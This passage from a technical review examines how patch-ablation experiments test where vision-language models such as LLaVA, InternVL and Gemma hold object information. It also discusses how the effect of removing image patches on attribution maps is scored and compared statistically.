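Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) ran the original experiment in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They compared two hypotheses, that information about an object stays in the tokens at its location and that the language model relies on high-norm tokens in the background. Their main model was LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that divides the picture into a 24 × 24 grid of patches and turns each patch into one image token, without pooling. The photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with hand-drawn outlines around the objects. They chose simple images with a single small example of the target object, then applied a filter that hid the object with noise, which left 4,318 images.

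Neo and colleagues replaced chosen tokens with an average image token, then had the model describe the image, answer whether the object was there, or complete an answer to a specific question such as "What is on the bed?" They measured the share of correct answers that became wrong.

They chose the tokens in five ways: the object's own tokens, those tokens with one or two rings of neighbours, tokens with a norm more than two standard deviations from the mean, random tokens, and the tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients. This attribution method adds up the gradient along a straight path from a neutral input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

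$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the logit of "Yes" when the model is asked whether the object is present. Because the path runs all the way to the neutral input, the method accounts for a large change in the input, unlike a plain gradient. The results for LLaVA-1.5 were as follows.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no | Specific question |
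|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and one ring | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and two rings | 60 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| High-norm | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 20.5% | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 20 | 33.3% | 20.5% | 17.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
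| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random | 250 | 24.4% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

These figures seem to rest on far fewer than 4,318 images. Every percentage in the description and yes/no columns is a multiple of 1/39, or of 1/41 in the random rows, so a single image probably accounts for about 2.5 points. The results for LLaVA-Phi, the study's second model, are firmer because the percentages fit samples of roughly 1,100 descriptions and 500 yes/no answers. In that model, removing the object tokens and one ring of tokens around them spoiled 82.9% of descriptions and 86.5% of yes/no answers. Removing forty tokens chosen by integrated gradients spoiled 61.5% of descriptions and 26.6% of yes/no answers, while removing forty random tokens spoiled 8.5% of descriptions and no yes/no answers.

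Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL-3.5. InternVL merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one, which leaves a 16 × 16 grid per view, the same size as Gemma's. The models had to list all objects in the picture, and the score was the share of target objects they named.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
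|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Object | 19.4% | 31.4% | 33.2% |
| Object and one ring | 11.3% | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Integrated gradients, 8% of tokens | 44.0% | 49.2% | 74.7% |
| Integrated gradients, 16% of tokens | 37.3% | 44.8% | 71.0% |
| Random, 8% of tokens | 56.6% | 63.9% | 83.1% |
| High-norm | 59.5% | 65.0% | 83.4% |

The object's tokens made up 8% of the image in LLaVA, and 13% and 10% of the two kinds of view that InternVL receives. The starting scores are below 100%, presumably because the filter that required each model to identify the object used a different question. The order was the same on a second set of photographs, Pascal VOC, where InternVL's score fell from 97.1% to 52.9% without the object's tokens, and to 89.3% without an equal number of tokens chosen by integrated gradients.

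In these models, most of the information needed to name an object is at or near the object's position. Two further experiments indicate what form it takes. Neo and colleagues passed the vectors at image positions through the language model's output layer (the "logit lens") to see which word each was closest to. In the best layer for each image, 23.7% of the positions on large objects gave the object's name. *CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same kind of test to video, replaced the object's tokens with the embedding of its written name. This brought accuracy on open questions back up to 82.9%, from 17.3% when the tokens held only an average.

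The order of the image tokens hardly affects object naming. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the tokens, LLaVA-7B named 62.4% of the objects, slightly more than before. However, it could no longer locate them, and its score for drawing a box around the object fell from 35.3% to 1.9%.

### How far the information spreads

In the data from Neo and colleagues, also ablating one ring of neighbours adds about 21 tokens to the object's 12.6 and more than doubles the damage in all three tests. Ablating 40 random tokens does almost nothing, so the number of tokens cannot explain the increase. The encoder most likely spreads information about the object over the adjacent patches.

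Two other causes may contribute. An outline can miss patches that contain a sliver of the object, and removing the ring also removes the object's immediate surroundings, such as the plate under a fork. Schaumlöffel and colleagues reduced the first problem by counting every token whose patch overlapped the object by at least one pixel. Removing the ring still caused a further drop of 8 points in LLaVA-7B, 16 in LLaVA-13B and almost 10 in InternVL, so missed slivers don't fully explain the effect. Neither study separates the effect of spread from that of lost context.

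Tokens within an object repeat much of the same information. An object that covers 8% of LLaVA's grid has about 46 tokens. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced 48% of all image tokens at random, they must have replaced about 22 of those 46 on average, yet LLaVA-7B's score fell only from 58.1% to 54.8%. Replacing just the object's interior, about 17 tokens, lowered it to 55.3%. Replacing all 46 lowered it to 19.4%, so almost all of the loss occurs after about half of the object's tokens have been replaced.

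This is a problem for tests that stop after a few patches. If a map correctly marks a large boat and the experimenter removes five of the boat's twenty tokens, the model may still be able to name it from the other fifteen. The small drop would reflect how much of the boat is left. A map that put its top patches on a small object could look better because five patches cover the whole object.

### High-norm tokens

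Removing the high-norm tokens had almost no effect in either study of photographs. It spoiled 5.1% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, or two images, and LLaVA-7B named slightly more objects without them. Removing them also had little effect on the video models that Zhang and colleagues tested. LLaVA-NeXT's video version lost 2.0 points on open questions without its 13 high-norm tokens and 2.3 points without 100 random ones.

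Satellite images are an exception. In *GeoLLaVA-8K*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with LLaVA-1.5 on 1,189 questions about satellite images. Removing an average of 3.6 high-norm tokens spoiled 18.1% of descriptions and 9.7% of answers. Removing five random tokens spoiled 6.7% and 1.1%, and removing 50 did about as much damage as removing the high-norm ones. The original experiment used the same model, so the difference must come from the images, the questions or how the researchers selected them. Satellite images contain large areas of uniform sea, forest or field, the kind of patch on which high-norm tokens form, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference.

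Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) challenge this more directly in *To Sink or Not to Sink*. In LLaVA-7B they found three to five high-norm tokens per image, each receiving about seven times as much attention as an ordinary token. To see what the tokens held, they ran the language model with attention to image tokens switched off, so no token could draw on the others, and recorded the word each one produced. On 300 photographs of cats and 300 of people, the high-norm tokens mostly gave words for the main object, which ordinary tokens did much less often.

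Luo and colleagues show that a high-norm token can hold the identity of the main object, and the ablations show that the model can usually identify the object without that token. These results are compatible because dozens of tokens on the object hold the same information. Neo and Schaumlöffel removed the object's tokens and the high-norm tokens separately. Removing both together would be a decisive test of whether the high-norm tokens account for the 19.4% of objects that LLaVA-7B still named after the object's tokens were removed.

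The effect of high-norm tokens also depends on the kind of question. Luo and colleagues gave the model either only the high-norm tokens or only the others, on 600 pairs of images and questions. The model did well with only the high-norm tokens when asked about the overall content of a simple picture, but it did better without them when asked about details in a crowded picture. Naming a small object is more like a question about details, so the ablation results may not hold for a question such as what sort of place a photograph shows.

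Luo and colleagues report the same pattern for SigLIP-type encoders, which Gemma uses. In Gemma, however, a high-norm vector shares its image token with 15 neighbouring vectors, so ablating that token removes the neighbours too.

High-norm tokens are still worth including as a control when testing a new map, because many attribution methods multiply an activation by a gradient, and a very long vector can score highly through its length alone. If a map's top patches fall on empty sky, removing the high-norm tokens as a separate set helps show whether the model depends on them or the map has merely picked out long vectors.

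### When an outline beats a gradient map

On these pictures, the tokens selected by integrated gradients usually mattered less than the object's tokens, even though integrated gradients uses the model's derivatives and an outline of the object contains no information about the model. In InternVL, replacing 48% of all tokens in the order given by integrated gradients left a score of 59.5%, while replacing only the object's tokens left 33.2%.

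The filter explains part of the gap, since it keeps only pictures in which the object's region is decisive. The way each study used the gradient map also put the map at a disadvantage. Neo and colleagues computed it for the yes/no question but used the same ranking for descriptions and specific questions, which have other target tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues ranked tokens by the size of the attribution, apparently ignoring its sign. If so, a token that strongly lowers the object's score would rank as high as one that strongly raises it, even though removing the first would increase the score.

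Redundancy is another reason an outline can do more damage than any map that scores tokens one by one, even if the scores are accurate. Suppose 40 tokens each hold enough information to name the boat. All 40 have to be removed, because any one left behind is sufficient. A ranking by individual scores may pick 25 of them and 15 tokens elsewhere, and the model will still name the boat, whereas an outline removes a complete block.

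The outline is thus a demanding control for photographs of clearly visible objects. A new attribution map that beats an outline with the same number of tokens contains information about the model that a person could not get by looking at the picture.

### Information in two places

InternVL shows the effect of redundancy clearly because it receives each picture both as a small version of the whole (the global view) and as up to six enlarged sections (the local views). The object appears in both kinds of view, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed its tokens from one kind at a time.

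Without the object in the global view, the share of objects named fell by 9.5 points. Without it in the local views, the fall was 6.6 points. Anyone who ran only these two tests might conclude that the object's tokens are worth about 16 points in total. When the object was missing from both, the score fell by 50.1 points. The part that neither single removal reveals is

$$D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{global}} - D_{\text{local}} = 50.1 - 9.5 - 6.6 = 34.0$$

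where $D$ is the drop in points. The value of a view thus depends on what else is there. Removing the object from the local views costs 6.6 points while the global view is intact, and 40.6 points once the object is already gone from the global view.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the views as complementary rather than redundant. That description fits drawing a box, where the global view alone was worth 36.4 points and the local views 9.7. But either view was usually enough to name the object, so for the purposes of an ablation test, the views are largely redundant on that task.

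Gemma 3 receives one view by default, but the same calculation applies wherever the same evidence appears twice, as with the two boats in the harbour or two halves of one boat. Removing patches in growing groups helps distinguish redundant patches from irrelevant ones, because the drop for a redundant group appears once the last copy is gone.

A study of spatial reasoning shows how easily a single removal can mislead. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, used 614 photographs of two objects, in which a model had to draw a box around each and say, for example, whether one was to the left of the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the relation right in 96.1% of cases. After Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens of the target object, its score for the box around that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but it still got 94.8% of the relations right. Replacing an equal number of random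 tokens gave 95.4%. With one ring of neighbours added, the relation score fell to 89.7%, against 94.5% for random tokens. (The results for LLaVA-7B say nothing about relations, since its 24.8% was at chance level for four options from the start.)

The small drop in the relation score after replacing an object's tokens does not show that the model ignored the object's location, although Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can judge how objects relate without locating them precisely. They replaced the tokens of only one object at a time, and in a photograph of two objects, the position of one nearly determines the relation. If the mug is on the right, the other object is probably to its left. The identical average tokens may also mark where the missing object stood, much as the shape of a mask can reveal the answer to a classifier. When Liu and colleagues instead blocked the text from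 attending to the object's positions in all layers, the relation score fell by more than when they blocked random positions. This would be expected if the replaced tokens had marked the object's location, but also if the blocked positions covered both objects.

### What random patches measure

Editing random patches shows how much damage comes from editing tokens at all, which is the baseline for all these comparisons. The baseline was close to zero in most of the experiments on photographs, but the video results show that it is still needed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 100 random tokens in the image-trained version of LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy on open questions fell by 14.8 points. It fell by 15.1 points with 500 random tokens and by 14.7 with 900.

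A loss that stays the same from 100 to 900 ablated tokens cannot come from the content of those tokens. It may come from how the questions were selected. Zhang and colleagues kept only those that the model had answered correctly, so the score started at 100% and could only fall. Some of those answers may have been so close that any edit would change them. Ablating the 13 high-norm tokens in the same model lowered the score by 15.3 points. Without the random rows for comparison, that drop would look like an effect specific to high-norm tokens. Ablating the object's tokens lowered the score by 59.5 points, about 45 more than ablating random tokens did. The comparison on Gemma by Damianos and colleagues has no random baseline, so the loss from ablating random tokens there is unknown.

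Removing random patches can also give too low a baseline. All these studies drew random tokens from across the picture, so most of the removed tokens still had neighbours with overlapping information. Object tokens form a compact block, so removing them removes their neighbours too. Part of the difference between object and random tokens may therefore come from the shape of the removed set. A better control for a compact map is a block of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture.

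## How the effect of an ablation is measured and compared

The experiments on image tokens mostly counted how many correct answers became wrong after an ablation. Tests of attribution maps usually track the probability of the target token, which also shows changes too small to alter the answer. Other scales are possible, and the same pair of runs can show a large effect on one scale and almost none on another.

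### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

If the target token has probability $p_0$ in the original run and $p_1$ after the ablation, the experimenter can compute

$$\Delta p = p_0 - p_1, \qquad \Delta \log p = \log\frac{p_0}{p_1}, \qquad \Delta\,\text{log-odds} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

with natural logarithms. These measures can disagree about which ablation did more.

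| Fall in the target's probability | $\Delta p$ | $\Delta \log p$ | $\Delta$ log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.69 |
| 0.50 to 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

A fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.30 is two and a half times as large as a fall from 0.98 to 0.90, but in log-odds it is half as large. Log-odds follow the logits, where evidence for and against a word adds up, while probability flattens out near 0 and 1. The slope of probability with respect to log-odds is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.50 and about 0.02 at 0.98. The same small loss of evidence therefore lowers the probability about 13 times as much at 0.50 as at 0.98.

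A test that averages $\Delta p$ over many pictures gives most weight to those on which the model was undecided. Log-probability corrects this only at the low end, because near 1 its changes are nearly equal to changes in probability. Log-probability also lets a few pictures dominate the average. A fall from 0.50 to 0.0001 lowers it by 8.5, as much as about 17 falls from 0.50 to 0.30. Log-odds treat both ends alike, but they give an effect of 2.3 to a fall from 0.9999 to 0.999, a change few people would care about.

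Log-odds are the closest match to what a map computed from the gradient of a logit is meant to measure. Probability is more useful for the practical question of how likely the model is to output the word. If one map beats another on only one of these scales, the advantage may come from how confident the model was on particular pictures.

### Rival words, flipped answers and entropy

A drop in the probability of "boat" does not show which words gained. The logit difference $z_y - z_c$ compares the target $y$ with one chosen rival $c$. The softmax denominator cancels, so it equals $\log(p_y/p_c)$. (The target's logit alone is a poor measure, because adding the same number to every logit changes it and leaves all the probabilities as they were.)

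Suppose an ablation halves the probabilities of both "boat", from 0.62 to 0.31, and "ship", from 0.20 to 0.10. The probability of "boat" drops by 0.31, but the logit difference between the two words stays the same. The removed region supported some kind of vessel, and the model's preference for "boat" over "ship" came from elsewhere. The same ablation might greatly change the logit difference between "boat" and "car".

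Logit differences are common in research on language models, where test sets often supply the rival token. For example, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tests which internal components a language model needs for a task, using a benchmark that pairs each input with an altered one that has a different answer. Captions don't come with a rival token, so the experimenter has to pick one, for instance the second most likely token in the original run, and use it for every map.

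Arora and colleagues also warn that the logit difference has no upper bound. If the benchmark rescales it so that the intact model scores 1, a partly ablated model can score far above 1 at some settings, which can offset poor scores at others. They therefore add a measure that counts only how often the original answer still outranks the alternative.

The corresponding count in patch ablation is the share of answers that flip, meaning that the most likely token changes. It is easy to understand and lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores how far the answer's probability falls and which token replaces it. A fall from 0.98 to 0.55 does not flip the answer, while a fall from 0.36 to 0.34 does if another token has a probability of 0.35. A flip from "boat" to "ship" also counts the same as a flip from "boat" to "crossword". Arora and colleagues cite a related point from Makelov and colleagues (2024),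 that the logit difference reflects partial effects too small to change the output.

Entropy describes the whole distribution at once:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. A rise in entropy after an ablation means the model has become less certain, but does not show why. The following invented example has a vocabulary of three words.

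| Picture | boat | ship | crossword | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Hull removed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| A few black squares | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Many black squares | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Entropy depends only on the set of probabilities, not on which word has which. Removing the hull takes away the evidence that separates a boat from a ship, while the black squares make the picture resemble a crossword, but entropy rises by the same amount in both cases. The probability of "boat" doesn't distinguish these cases either, since it falls by 0.30 in both the second and third rows, but the rise in the probability of "crossword" does. With many black squares, the target's probability collapses and entropy returns to its starting value because the model is now confident of a wrong answer. Entropy can also fall when an ablation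 removes evidence for a rival word. A change in entropy is therefore weak evidence for a map unless the experimenter also reports the target's probability and which words gained probability.

### Scoring text that the model has already written

A vision-language model writes a sequence of tokens, so the experimenter has to decide how many of them to score. Recent protocols keep the original response fixed and recompute its probability with the altered picture. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* scores one token at a time:

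$$s_t(I) = \log P(T_t \mid T_{<t}, I)$$

Here $I$ is the picture, $T_t$ is the target token and $T_{<t}$ is the text before it, which stays the same in every run. The test covers only caption words that match an annotated object, so the average leaves out words such as "of" that depend little on the picture.

Yuan and colleagues score the whole response, including the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. They let the model generate up to 2,048 tokens once, freeze the result, and use it for every attribution method. With $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and the altered input $X$, their score is

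$$f(X) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

This score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Dividing by $n$ makes long and short responses comparable, but it makes the score less sensitive to a change in any single token. If an ablation cuts the probability of "boat" to a tenth of its value and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the score falls by 11% for a response of 20 tokens and by about 1% for one of 200.

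The fixed text can also tell the model what the picture shows. If the reasoning has already mentioned a white boat at the quay, the final answer "boat" is nearly certain even when the picture is altered, so a test on that token alone finds almost no effect. A score for the whole response includes the first mention of the boat, where the picture mattered. Neither score shows what the model would have written if it had received the altered picture from the start.

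The target is the model's own output, whether it is right or wrong. Yuan and colleagues included wrong responses in their tests and also reported them separately. When they removed image patches in the order given by their own method, the area under the curve was 0.333 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. The larger area means that the likelihood of incorrect answers fell more slowly. Two studies with different shares of correct answers could therefore get different scores from equally good maps.

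### One cut-off or a whole curve

The simplest test reports one number for the top $M$ patches, whereas deletion and insertion curves follow the score as more and more patches are removed or restored. With the baseline picture $B$ supplying the replaced pixels, and a mask $M_q$ that is 1 on the top fraction $q$ of the pixels and 0 elsewhere, *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* defines the two effects as

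$$\Delta^{\text{del}}(q) = s_t(I) - s_t\big((1-M_q)\odot I + M_q\odot B\big)$$

$$\Delta^{\text{ins}}(q) = s_t\big(M_q\odot I + (1-M_q)\odot B\big) - s_t(B)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Larger values are better in both.

The share of patches removed can change which of two maps scores better. Shen compared maps for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, including raw attention and a method that combines attention with gradients in the last twelve layers. Lower deletion scores are better. Over the first 5% of patches removed, raw attention scored 0.904 and the combined method scored 0.937. Over the first 15%, the combined method did better, with 0.802 against 0.813 for raw attention.

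Papers can also use similar labels for different quantities. Shen reports the average height of the curve up to 5%, 15% and 30%, whereas *Saliency-R1* reports its height at those points. If a curve falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.71 at the 5% mark, Shen's method gives 0.855 and the *Saliency-R1* method gives 0.71. These are also the best 5% deletion scores in the two papers (for *Saliency-R1*, on its caption dataset), so the gap between them may come only from the difference in definition.

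The area under a full curve removes the need to choose $M$, but it gives most weight to large masks. Yuan and colleagues split the ranked tokens into at most 20 groups of about equal size and run the model after each group, because one run per token would be slow. For a model such as Gemma with 256 image tokens, a group would contain about 13, so the top ten patches would all fall in the first group. Arora and colleagues found the same imbalance in their benchmark, where a random ordering gets an area of about 0.25 because the score has to rise from 0 to 1 in the second half of the range. They therefore compute the area on a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling of size the same weight. With 256 patches, the range from one to ten patches would make up about 42% of the area on that scale and under 4% on a linear one.

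Rescaling each curve between the scores for the intact and the fully replaced picture can magnify noise, because it divides by the difference between those scores, which is small when the response barely depends on the picture. Yuan and colleagues also force each curve to move in one direction by recording the lowest value so far during deletion and the highest so far during insertion. The resulting score therefore doesn't reflect cases in which removing a patch makes the response more likely, although this is a sign that the map ranked opposing evidence too high. They rank patches by the absolute value of their scores, which could produce such cases for any method that gives opposing patches negative scores.

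An area based on ranks does not depend on how large the scores are. A map that gives 90% of its total score to one patch gets the same area as a map that ranks the patches in the same order but spreads its score more evenly. Yuan and colleagues therefore also report a measure that adds a penalty when the share of the total score still in the picture differs from the share of the response's likelihood that remains. The penalty can change how methods rank. On the visual reasoning benchmark MMStar, with only image tokens removed, AttnLRP had a better deletion area than FlashTrace (0.384 against 0.394) but did worse with the penalty (0.547 against 0.528).

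### Why small budgets are common

Every deletion curve starts at the intact picture and ends at the fully replaced one, so all maps have the same score at both ends. At large budgets, the sets of removed patches must also overlap. If two maps each remove 90% of the patches, at least 80% of all patches are in both sets. Shen limits the budget to 30% because maps diverge most in the early part of the curve. The gap between the best map and the runner-up still grew within that range, from 0.049 at 5% to 0.102 at 30%, so the smallest budget doesn't necessarily separate maps best.

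*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* gives a mathematical reason to prefer small budgets. If the picture changes only slightly, the change in the target's log-probability is roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change multiplied by the slope of the log-probability with respect to that pixel. Under this approximation, the effects of separate changes add up, so it makes sense to rank patches by individual importance. Larger masks introduce interactions, saturation and unfamiliar inputs. Even a 10% budget may be too large for the approximation to hold, because painting over a tenth of a photograph changes those pixels a lot.

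Very small budgets have the opposite problem, because a model can often still name an object from what is left. Damianos and colleagues remove at most ten patches, probably 3.9% of the picture, which is less than the smallest budget in any of these protocols. Testing a few budgets between one patch and 30% of the picture would show whether a difference between maps lasts once the redundant copies are gone.

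### Necessity and sufficiency

Deletion tests whether the marked patches are necessary for the output when the rest of the image is intact, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient when the rest is replaced. The two tests give different results whenever patches interact.

| What the word requires | Remove one of the two objects | Show only one of the two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Either boat is enough for "boat" | Little or no loss | Full recovery |
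| Both objects are needed for "pair" | Full loss | Little or no recovery |

If every patch contributed independently on the scale used, deletion and insertion would give the same number for the same patches. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* reports very different numbers for the two. The paper compares an earlier method, TAM, with its own method, ERCR, which combines maps made from several resized copies of the picture. The figures are changes in the target's log-probability on COCO photographs.

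| Model | Map | Deletion, 10% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 10% | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | TAM | 0.942 | 2.182 | 2.000 | 2.792 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | ERCR | 1.205 | 2.403 | 2.209 | 2.825 |
| InternVL3-2B | TAM | 0.968 | 2.571 | 3.825 | 5.491 |
| InternVL3-2B | ERCR | 1.260 | 2.941 | 4.436 | 5.659 |

For InternVL3-2B, removing ERCR's top 10% of patches lowers the log-probability by 1.26, which on average leaves the target with about 28% of its original probability. Restoring the same 10% to an otherwise replaced picture raises the log-probability by 4.44. If restoring the whole picture raises it by about as much as restoring the top 30% does (5.66), then restoring only the other 90% would raise it by about 5.66 − 1.26 = 4.40. Either the top 10% or the remaining 90% would then supply most of the evidence on its own. This could happen because the encoder mixes information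 across patches, because objects repeat, or because the surroundings give clues to the target. It could also happen if the filling used to replace patches harms the model more when it covers most of the picture.

On InternVL3-2B, ERCR's insertion advantage over TAM shrinks from 0.61 at a 10% budget to 0.17 at 30%. By then, the patches restored using either map are enough for the model to name the object. The deletion advantage grows slightly, from 0.29 to 0.37, because there is still evidence left to remove.

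A method can therefore do well on one test and poorly on the other, so the choice of test can change which of two methods looks more faithful. *Saliency-R1* compared seven methods on 1,000 COCO photographs with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When 15% of the pixels were inserted, TAM came first, recovering 23.5% of the likelihood range against 14.4% for the paper's own method. When 15% were deleted, TAM came fifth, with 79.3% of the range left, and the paper's own method came first, with 59.5% left.

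Insertion also works poorly at very small budgets. At a 5% budget on the OpenPSG dataset, all seven methods in *Saliency-R1* scored below zero, meaning that restoring a few patches to a blank canvas made the response less likely than leaving it blank. Shen also found negative scores for some maps and attributes them to the choice of patches. But when every map scores below zero, the more likely cause is that the model handles scattered fragments on a blank canvas poorly.

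Another common design is to remove patches in two orders, most important first and least important first. Su and Luo subtract the area under the first curve from the area under the second. Removing all but the top $k$ patches leaves the same image as restoring the top $k$, provided the filling is the same. The least-important-first curve is then the insertion curve in reverse, so their score equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. The chance level is zero, because a random ranking gives the same curve on average in either order.

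Combining the two areas can hide which test gave a method its higher score. On ImageNet, Su and Luo report a higher combined score for their method, BiCAM, than for AGCAM. But AGCAM did better when the most important patches were removed first, with an area of 0.161 against 0.165 (lower is better). BiCAM's advantage came from removing the least important patches first, where its area was 0.548 against 0.530 (higher is better). Unlike AGCAM, BiCAM keeps negative scores, which place patches that count against the class at the bottom of the ranking. Removing those patches first should help the classifier or at least do little harm. BiCAM's lead on this dataset therefore comes from identifying dispensable or opposing patches, and is not evidence that it ranks the top patches better.

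### Comparing two maps on the same pictures

Effects vary more between pictures than between reasonable maps. Removing ten patches may ruin a caption that hangs on a small object and leave another untouched. Two maps should therefore face the same pictures, target tokens, preceding text, replacement and $M$, and the analysis should use the difference within each picture:

$$d_i = e_{A,i} - e_{B,i}, \qquad \bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

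Here $e_{A,i}$ is the effect of map $A$'s patches on picture $i$, $n$ is the number of pictures, $s$ is a standard deviation, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two maps' effects. The middle expression is an approximate 95% confidence interval for the average difference.

Suppose map A lowers the target's probability by an average of 0.30 over 100 pictures and map B lowers it by 0.25. The drops have a standard deviation of 0.25 for each map, and the two maps' drops have a correlation of 0.8 across pictures. An analysis that treats the results as two unrelated samples gives a difference of 0.05 ± 0.07, which is compatible with no advantage for A. A paired analysis, which compares the maps on each picture, gives 0.05 ± 0.03. The interval is narrower because pairing removes the variation that arises when ablation lowers the probability more in some pictures than in others, whichever map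 is used.

The picture should be the unit of analysis. If the experimenter tests five words from each of 100 captions, the 500 results come from only 100 independent pictures, and a confidence interval that treats all 500 as independent would be too narrow. The experimenter can average the results within each picture first, or use the bootstrap, which draws pictures at random with replacement, keeps all the words of each drawn picture together, and recalculates the average many times to see how much it varies. The bootstrap also works better with the skewed distributions that log-probabilities produce.

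The main faithfulness tables in the four papers on vision-language models give averages without confidence intervals. Shen gives margins of error for a separate table on agreement with human attention, but not for the deletion and insertion scores. Those scores include results for a reference map averaged from at least three people's attention, which did slightly better than the best computed map on every score. At 5% deletion the scores were 0.852 and 0.855, and without an interval readers can't tell whether the difference is due to chance. ERCR beats its two rivals in all 24 comparisons (four models, three budgets and two tests), which is reassuring, but the budgets are nested and the tests share pictures, so the results amount to far fewer than 24 independent confirmations.

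Su and Luo use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. It doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell-shaped distribution. With enough pictures, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so the size of the difference and its confidence interval matter more than the p-value.

A study that compares two maps at three values of $M$ with two outcome measures makes six comparisons, and each one could show a difference by chance. Arora and colleagues combine the Wilcoxon test with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. With six comparisons and the usual 5% level, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0083 to count as significant. Choosing one value of $M$ and one measure before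 running the test avoids most of the problem.

### When two maps choose the same patches

Two attribution maps for the same model and word often have many of their top patches in common. Two random sets of ten patches from 256 would share 0.4 patches on average, so two top-ten sets that share seven overlap heavily. Any difference between the effects of ablating them comes from the three patches unique to each set and from how those three interact with the shared seven.

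Let $S$ be the shared patches, $A'$ and $B'$ the patches that only one map chose, and $E$ the effect of removing a set. The interaction $I(S,A')$ is the extra effect of removing $S$ and $A'$ together, beyond the sum of their separate effects. The shared term $E(S)$ cancels, which leaves

$$E(S\cup A') - E(S\cup B') = \big[E(A') - E(B')\big] + \big[I(S,A') - I(S,B')\big]$$

Suppose the experimenter measures these drops in probability for one picture.

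| Removed patches | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| The shared seven | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The map's own three, alone | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Interaction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Ablating map A's ten patches has the larger effect, by 0.06. Yet the three patches that only map A selected matter less than map B's three when the rest of the picture is intact, and matter more only after the shared seven are gone. This could happen if all ten of map A's patches lay on the boat and the model could still name it from the last three, while map B's three lay on the water and contributed a little whether or not the shared seven were present. The result shows that map A's set of ten is more damaging to remove, but not that its three patches are individually more important.

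The totals alone, 0.42 and 0.36, also make the maps look more similar than the patches they select. Once the shared patches are removed, removing the three patches unique to map A adds 0.12, and removing the three unique to map B adds 0.06. Measuring this takes three more runs per picture, one for the shared patches and one for each map's unique patches.

Overlap also affects the average over pictures. When two maps give the same set of patches, the ablations are identical and the difference in their effects is zero. If this happens on 60 of 100 pictures, an average difference of 0.02 over all 100 means an average difference of 0.05 over the 40 where the sets differ.

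## How sparse autoencoders and transcoders produce a patch map

To get one score per patch from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder, a researcher combines its features with a gradient, since neither tool scores patches by itself. Damianos and colleagues use the same formula and gradient for both tools, so any difference between their maps must come from the features.

### One formula, two training targets

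Each vector in Gemma's language model has 2,560 entries, and a single entry usually responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that the model stores many more concepts than it has entries by giving them overlapping directions. This works because only a few concepts are present at a time. A dictionary tries to undo the overlap by rewriting the vector as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero. SAEs and transcoders both compute

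$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ has one row per feature, and ReLU sets negative results to zero, giving the activation $f_i$ of feature $i$. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is the feature's decoder vector $d_i$. The output $\hat{y}$ is the sum of all decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Damianos and colleagues use 40,960 features in each layer, 16 times the width of the model.

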